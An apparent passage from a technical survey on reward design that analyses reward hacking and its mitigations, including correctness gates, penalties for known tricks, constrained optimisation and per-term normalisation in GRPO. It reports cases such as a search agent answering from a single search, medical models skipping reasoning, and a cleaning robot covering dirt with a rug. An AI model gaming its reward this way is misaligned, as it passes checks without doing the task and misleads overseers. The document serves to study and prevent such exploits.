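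After the first round, the models mainly adjusted coefficients. The researchers measured how far four systems' rewards were from the ones that came with the tasks, after removing any potential-based shaping. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distance shrank significantly in one of the 40 combinations of system and task and grew in ten. A reward's distance from the original was also almost unrelated to how well its agent performed.

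Much of the benefit of revising a reward after watching the agent may come from having many attempts. With a budget of 16 rewards on the same ten tasks, Eureka did about equally well on seven of them whether it wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. Revision helped on the other three, which were among the harder tasks.

A search of this kind also exploits any flaw in the measure it uses to pick winners. Two of the paper's authors rated videos of the trained agents, including 67 policies for a simulated humanoid that was supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of these policies earned more than 75% of the return that counts as success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well. The fault is therefore in the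 benchmark's own reward function, which rewards posture and speed without requiring a human-like gait. There were only two raters and both knew the project, but few people would disagree that hopping backwards is not walking.

Unnatural movement can also be dangerous. A robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

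### Should the true reward come first?

Knox and colleagues want designers to settle the true reward first and then tune only the separate hints, unless watching an agent changes their minds about what they want.

The Hungry Thirsty study is good evidence for their view. The participants knew the true measure and could have used it as the reward. It was the best of the 107 rewards that Booth and colleagues tested, for both PPO and A2C. Nearly all of the participants tinkered with the reward anyway, and about half ended up with one that rewarded the wrong behaviour. In tasks where success is rare, though, designers need hints as well as the true measure, and some way of tuning those hints.

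The crystal and humanoid cases are harder to reconcile with the view, because both fields already had an accepted measure of success and it was wrong. Prakash and colleagues could have adopted the benchmark as their true reward from the start and still ended up with repacked magnesium. They learned from looking at the generator's output that single elements shouldn't count. This fits the exception that Knox and colleagues allow, which may be more common than they suggest, since people often can't say what they want until they see something that technically meets their stated criteria.

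It still seems right to write down a measure of success before the first training run and to keep it separate from the reward. Designers can then change the reward's hints whenever that speeds up learning, but should change the measure only when they can explain why the old one was wrong without mentioning the agent's score. Prakash and colleagues could give such an explanation, because a new packing of magnesium isn't a new compound, whatever score the generator gets.

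Old exploits are also worth keeping. Designers can pair a trajectory that once fooled the reward with a good one, and every later version of the reward should rank the pair correctly before anyone trains on it. CARD similarly checks whether a new reward scores stored successes above stored failures. The pairs have to be hard to rank, though. BIRD reports a check during development in which all of about 600 candidate rewards scored an expert robot above one moving at random.

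## Replacing the plain sum with gates, constraints or priorities

With a plain sum, an agent gets reward from each term regardless of how it does on the others, and changing the weights doesn't alter that. Some designers therefore change the form of the reward: they make one term depend on another, put limits on some terms, rank the terms, or put off choosing the weights.

### A search agent that scored higher as it got worse

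Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia text. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | Sign | What it measures | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (F1) | + | Overlap between the answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1 | Wrong answers |
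| Grounding | + | Overlap between the answer and the passages found | Answering from memory |
| Cost | − | Number of searches | Endless searching |
| Redundancy | − | Similarity between queries | Repeating a search |
| Actions | − | Malformed commands | Broken searches |

At step 500, the training reward was rising and the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when the agent's output grew until it hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

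The agent seems to have exploited the reward by searching once and answering from whatever came back. At step 1,000 in the log, it made about one search per question and had a grounding score of about 88%. A single search keeps the cost and redundancy penalties low, and an answer taken from its results is well grounded, but many questions need two facts and therefore two searches. Verma writes instead that the agent learned to search a lot.

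### Paying for good behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma's fix was to multiply the four behaviour terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1·σ(F1) × (behaviour terms)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gate takes these values:

| F1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0.052 | 0.172 | 0.311 | 0.468 | 0.731 |

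Suppose the agent answers one question wrongly after a single tidy search, and another correctly after three overlapping ones:

| Answer | F1 | Behaviour terms | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but tidy | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Right but messy | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

Both rewards rank the right answer higher, but the agent has to choose how to search before it knows whether it will be right. Suppose that on hard questions a tidy search leads to the right answer 10% of the time and a thorough one 30% of the time, with the same behaviour terms as in the table. Under the plain sum, tidy searching earns 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 on average and thorough searching earns 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Under the gated reward, tidy searching earns 0.13 and thorough searching 0.26, so the agent does better by searching thoroughly.

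The gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong. An agent that repeats the same query ten times and then answers wrongly gets 0, the same as if it had searched once, so it has no reason to limit its searches on questions it can't answer. Heavy penalties cause a worse problem, because if the behaviour terms add up to less than about −1.37, a right answer scores below 0 and the agent would do better to answer wrongly. Under the plain sum, a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one with the same behaviour.

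Verma prefers a smooth gate to one that jumps from 0 to 1, partly because a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. Differentiability matters little here, since this kind of training uses only the reward's value, not its slope. A better reason is that a smooth gate opens a little for a partly right answer, so the agent gets some guidance before it can answer fully.

### Two awkward results

Verma trained versions with parts of the design removed to see which ones mattered. One removed part was Clip-Cov, which restrains the updates that would most reduce the variety of the model's output.

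| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | Searched excessively and collapsed; stopped near step 600 |
| Plain sum, no gate | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gate, no Clip-Cov | Survived, but progress was erratic |
| Gate with a constant weight | Worst of the four |

The first two results don't fit the explanation that the plain sum caused the collapse. The correctness-only agent collapsed even though it had no behaviour terms to exploit. The agent with the plain sum didn't collapse this time, possibly because it trained with Clip-Cov. It seems fair to conclude, as Verma does, that the gate improves the quality of learning but isn't what keeps training from collapsing.

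The tests also don't show that the agent needs all five terms. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory near step 618, Verma paused the one without the cost term near step 250, and the one without the redundancy term hadn't produced a result when the book came out.

The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the same final model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't found out why. The 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point drop during the original exploit. The gated agent with Clip-Cov still scored highest among its versions in both evaluations. But the result comes from one small model trained on one or a few GPUs. On six standard benchmarks, the model averaged 28.2%, below the 33.9% of a published search agent with 3 billion parameters.

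### Gates that never open

Verma warns that a correctness gate can't help an agent that is almost never correct. If F1 is close to 0 on nearly every attempt, the behaviour terms contribute almost nothing, and the agent again has almost no reward to learn from. To avoid this, designers can first train the model on worked examples, give credit for partial answers, or start with easier questions.

*AP-GRPO* (2026), a method for reconstructing the speech of people with speech disorders, deals with a milder form of this problem. When a reward multiplies a gate by a quality score, improving the gate raises the reward very little while quality is poor. If both are 0.1, doubling the gate raises the product only from 0.01 to 0.02. *AP-GRPO* instead adds the logarithm of the gate to the quality score, so doubling the gate adds 0.69 to the reward whatever the quality.

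### Hints that count only on success

The same idea can help stop agents from exploiting a bonus meant as a hint. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, trained language models on maths problems, with eight attempts at each. They added a bonus for attempts that differed from the others in wording or in the formulas used, because varied attempts are more likely to include a new way to solve a hard problem.

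They present the bonus as potential-based shaping. But the potential is the diversity of the text so far, and it isn't reset to 0 when the answer ends. The hints therefore add up to

γᵀ × diversity of the finished answer

where T is the number of steps. This is the leftover term that Grześ showed can change the best policy, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

In the paper's experiment, giving the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, made the answers extremely long and sharply reduced accuracy. A long answer has more room to be different. Adding a length penalty kept the answers shorter, but accuracy was still poor. Training worked when only correct answers received the bonus. The best version averaged 43.1 on six maths tests, compared with 40.7 for similar training without the bonus.

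Hu and colleagues also capped the bonus and reduced its weight during training, and they had to choose the cap and the schedule by hand. The cap matters even when the bonus depends on success. If a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus adds up to b, an agent gains by giving up any share of its successes smaller than

b / (1 + b)

in exchange for the full bonus on the rest. With b = 0.1, it could give up almost one success in eleven. A gate on success guarantees that no wrong answer beats a right one, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will be right as often as it could be.

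### A penalty for each known trick

Designers who have seen a particular exploit can also keep the sum and penalise the exploit directly. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for a model that answers multiple-choice medical questions. The model should write its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. Models trained on correctness alone had learned to put the answer straight into the reasoning section with no reasoning, or to write their reasoning before that section began. The new reward is

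R = w₁ × correctness − w₂ × early answer − w₃ × misplaced text

Software detects an early answer by comparing the reasoning section with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity in meaning exceeds a threshold, the penalty is the similarity score times w₂. The last term is a fixed penalty for writing more than a set number of words before the reasoning section. Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning and less reward hacking, with good accuracy.

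The designer has to choose three weights, two thresholds, the size of the fixed penalty and the list of phrases. A model could probably lower its similarity score by surrounding the early answer with padding, which is no better than giving no reasoning. The published formula for correctness gives 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. It doesn't define a value for a right answer in the wrong format, which is what a successful exploit produces.

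### Limits in place of weights

People often find it easier to say how much of something they will tolerate than how many points it should cost. In constrained optimisation, the designer picks one quantity to maximise and sets a limit d on the average amount of another, such as collisions. The software then maximises

J(reward) − λ × (J(cost) − d)

where J is the average per episode and λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is a weight that adjusts itself. After each round of training, the software updates it:

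λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J(cost) − d))

The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while it stays below it. The number η sets how fast this happens.

The careful car makes 100 units of progress without colliding, and the fast car makes 130 but averages half a collision per drive. Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per drive and η is 10. The multiplier λ starts at 0, so training first produces the fast car, and λ rises by 4 per round. After about 15 rounds, λ passes 60 and the careful car scores higher. λ then falls by 1 per round until the fast car scores higher again. From then on, training produces the fast car in about one round out of five.

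Averaged over the rounds, the cars collide 0.1 times per drive, as specified. But the designers have to release one car, and if they stop training in the wrong round, it will collide five times as often as permitted. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises this objection to applying the method to language models. The guarantees hold only for an average of the policies that training passes through, and nobody can obtain that average policy by averaging a large model's parameters.

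*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to the part of the cost above the limit. In the example, any penalty above 60 per excess collision makes the best policy a mixture that drives fast on one trip in five, for 106 units of progress and 0.1 collisions. The designer has to make the penalty large enough but doesn't need an exact value. Neither the multiplier nor the fixed penalty can reach compromises that no set of weights selects, such as the moderate car, which lies below the line between the other two.

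### Choosing the limit

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) scores an episode 1 for each rule it breaks and 0 for each rule it keeps, so the limit for a rule is the share of episodes that may break it. In one test, an agent crosses a grid where 20% of the squares are lava and its battery drains as it goes. It may touch lava in at most 1% of episodes and let its battery run low in at most 1%. A regulator or a passenger could understand and dispute a limit like that more easily than a weight of −0.00002.

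An agent will usually use up the whole allowance if breaking the rule is profitable. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) shows this for agents that work within a spending budget. The multiplier rises when the agent overspends more often than the target rate and falls when it overspends less often. If the multiplier settles above zero and below its cap, the agent must be overspending at exactly the target rate. A team that allows red-light violations on 1% of trips because it expects few violations may therefore get an agent that runs red lights on the full 1%.

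A limit can also be too strict. If no policy can meet it, the multiplier keeps rising until the task reward hardly matters, and the agent may do best by not attempting the task.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained language models on a combination of simple reward models, each of which scores one aspect of a text's quality. Past a certain point, a higher score on one of these reward models goes with worse text. Their method keeps each score from passing that point and uses Lagrange multipliers in place of hand-set weights.

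The designer still has to find the points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplemented the method, found them by training agents to maximise the reward model and checking when a trusted evaluator's score stopped rising, which meant letting the exploit happen once. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the points depend on how strongly the component reward models correlate, so measuring each one separately can give the wrong points. They also developed a way to search for the points during a single training run.

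How quickly the multipliers change is another setting. The original method used a smooth function to keep them between −1 and 1. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, this made them react so slowly that they stayed high long after the agent had met a limit.

Safe RLHF, a related method, maximises a score for helpfulness while keeping the average of a separate score for harm below a threshold. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as more complex and less stable than ordinary training on human feedback, because the model and the multiplier on the harm constraint change at the same time.

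### A robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a very simple constraint. A robot on a 25-square grid is supposed to carry the dirt from four squares to a bin, but it can also cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, and the robot's reward is the increase in that count plus a potential-based shaping term. After 500 episodes of training, the robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

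Osei then subtracted 2 points for each patch covered, and 2 more if the robot was still carrying dirt at the end. The new agent covered no patches and delivered two of the four. The multiplier stayed at 2, so this was really a weighted penalty. A version that adjusts the multiplier or enforces a hard limit remains future work.

The paper proves a neat identity for this grid:

sensor gain = dirt delivered + number of violations

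A violation is a patch of dirt that is covered or still in the robot's hands at the end of an episode. The dirt delivered equals the sensor gain minus the number of violations, so if software stopped the agent after K violations, the amount delivered could never be more than K below the sensor gain. But this fix works because the designer can detect every violation, and a designer who can do that already has the true reward. A real cleaning company with a cheap sensor presumably can't detect dirt hidden under rugs.

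The results are weaker than the proof, and they come from a single layout. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty wasn't the only change. That agent also ended the final test carrying a patch it hadn't delivered, which is one of the two violations. The published totals for the first agent are slightly inconsistent, since its sensor reading rose from 20 to 23 but the check of the identity gives a gain of 2.

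### Putting the terms on one scale during training

A self-adjusting multiplier is useful only if raising it strengthens its own term without changing the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common method of reinforcement learning for language models, can violate this condition. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and the others less likely.

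The usual practice with several reward terms is to add them up before normalising the total. Each term then influences training in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation within the group of answers. Suppose half of 16 answers are right and one of the 16 breaks a safety rule. Correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the rule 0.24, so with equal weights correctness has about twice the influence. Girgis and colleagues prove that raising one multiplier also changes the divisor, which alters the influence of every other term. Their method normalises each term separately and then adds up the results. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and a maths task, it kept to the limits better than normalising the sum did, and performed the task at least as well.

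Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, make the same change for ordinary weighted rewards. They point out that normalising a total also discards information. Take two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one of the rewards, the normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both rewards, the scores are exactly the same. With separate normalisation they become −1.41 and 1.41. (The software then rescales the scores across the whole batch, to keep them from growing with the number of rewards.)

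They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format, and averaged the results over five runs. Normalising the two rewards separately raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out the division gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted output.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples doesn't work, however. Three answers each earn a total of 1, the first two from one reward and the third from the other. Normalising the total gives every answer zero, and they expect normalising each reward separately to do better. But the two rewards sum to 1 for every answer, so with equal weights their normalised scores cancel and every answer gets zero again.

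Two other papers from 2026 also found benefits from separate normalisation. *LightningRL* trains language models for both accuracy and speed. Removing the separate normalisation made training noisier and slower and lowered its best result. *Arena-T2I Hard* found that training an image generator only to follow instructions lowered its score for human appeal, and training it only for appeal made it follow instructions less well. Training on both with separate normalisation raised both scores.

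Dividing by a small spread, however, magnifies small differences. If 15 of 16 answers have the right format, the sixteenth is 3.9 standard deviations below the average. In a group split evenly between right and wrong answers, each answer is 1 standard deviation from the average. One formatting slip can therefore count almost four times as much as a wrong answer. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this kind of division also amplifies noise, with a minimum error that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks.

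Several newer methods are meant to reduce such side effects, though none determines how much each term should matter to people. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) lowers the weight of rewards that the model already earns reliably. *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the summed reward and changes only the divisor, so that rewards on a large scale don't dominate it. *SAW* (2026) adjusts the weights according to the stage of training, and *DVAO* (2026) adjusts them according to the variance of the rewards.

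Verma tried four versions of separate normalisation on the search agent, and none beat the gated sum. Two of them crashed or ran out of memory, which weakens the evidence. Verma blames correlation between the terms, since an agent that searches well also tends to ground its answers and spend more. Yet the same book says the correctness-only agent collapsed because it lacked the other terms, which measure different things and so keep training going when correctness stalls. Both explanations may be partly true, but they are in tension.

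A simpler explanation is that normalising five terms separately gives the four behaviour terms much more influence than they had in the sum. With gated penalties it can be worse. Suppose two of four answers are right, and each right answer carries a gated cost penalty of 0.05:

| Answer | Correctness | Cost | Correctness, normalised | Cost, normalised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −0.05 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
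| Right | 1 | −0.05 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A penalty that was a twentieth of the reward for a right answer now cancels it completely.

### Putting one term first

Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments), with 1 point for a right answer and 1 for staying within the limit. Length is much easier to control than correctness. In a run with a small model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. With a larger model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 and then to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

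They then paid the length reward only for right answers. The results on AIME, a difficult maths competition, were:

| Training of the larger model | Right answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Total normalised, length always counts | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Terms normalised separately, length always counts | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Total normalised, length counts if right | 53.3% | 29.2% |
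| Terms normalised separately, length counts if right | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version solved more problems than the untrained model. Once the length reward depended on correctness, changing its weight also had a more predictable effect.

Liu and colleagues describe this design as forcing the model to maximise the more important reward first. That is true for single answers but, as with the diversity bonus, not for average reward. Short answers that are right 60% of the time earn 1.2 points on average, while long answers that are always right earn 1.

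A strict priority ordering ranks policies by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. If accuracy came first, no amount of brevity could make up for any loss of accuracy, and the designer would choose an order instead of weights.

Under a strict priority order, a tiny difference in the first objective overrides all the others. Suppose avoiding collisions comes first and progress second. A parked car that never collides then ranks above a careful car that collides once in a million drives, however much progress the careful car makes. Lower priorities matter only when higher ones tie, and exact ties are rare when software measures objectives to several decimal places, so a comfort term in third place might never affect anything. Designers usually need a tolerance, such as treating two policies as equally safe if their collision rates differ by less than one in 100,000. But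 they have to choose that tolerance by hand, much like the threshold in a constraint, and setting it too high lets the agent trade collisions for progress again, which the ordering was meant to prevent.

### Leaving the weights until later

Multi-objective training keeps the terms separate and produces a range of policies, so that people can choose between trade-offs after seeing what each leads to. In the simplest version, the designers train one agent for each set of weights. The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of terms. Five terms have four independent ratios between their weights, and trying ten values of each would take 10,000 runs.

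An agent can instead receive the trade-off as an input. The agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* are told how much of their budget is left and train with a separate multiplier for each budget, so a user can set the budget when assigning a task. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and harm while the model generates its answer.

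Somebody still has to choose the terms and the range of trade-offs, and eventually the trade-off itself. If the car's progress term rewards circling a roundabout, every agent trained with a substantial weight on progress may circle, which leaves passengers little choice among those agents. Letting people set the balance at the time of use also lets a careless operator set it badly.

People choosing between finished agents need to see more than the totals. Verma describes two search agents with the same accuracy, one that searched for evidence and one that answered from memory. Accuracy alone would not distinguish them, but only the first is likely to cope with questions about facts it never memorised.
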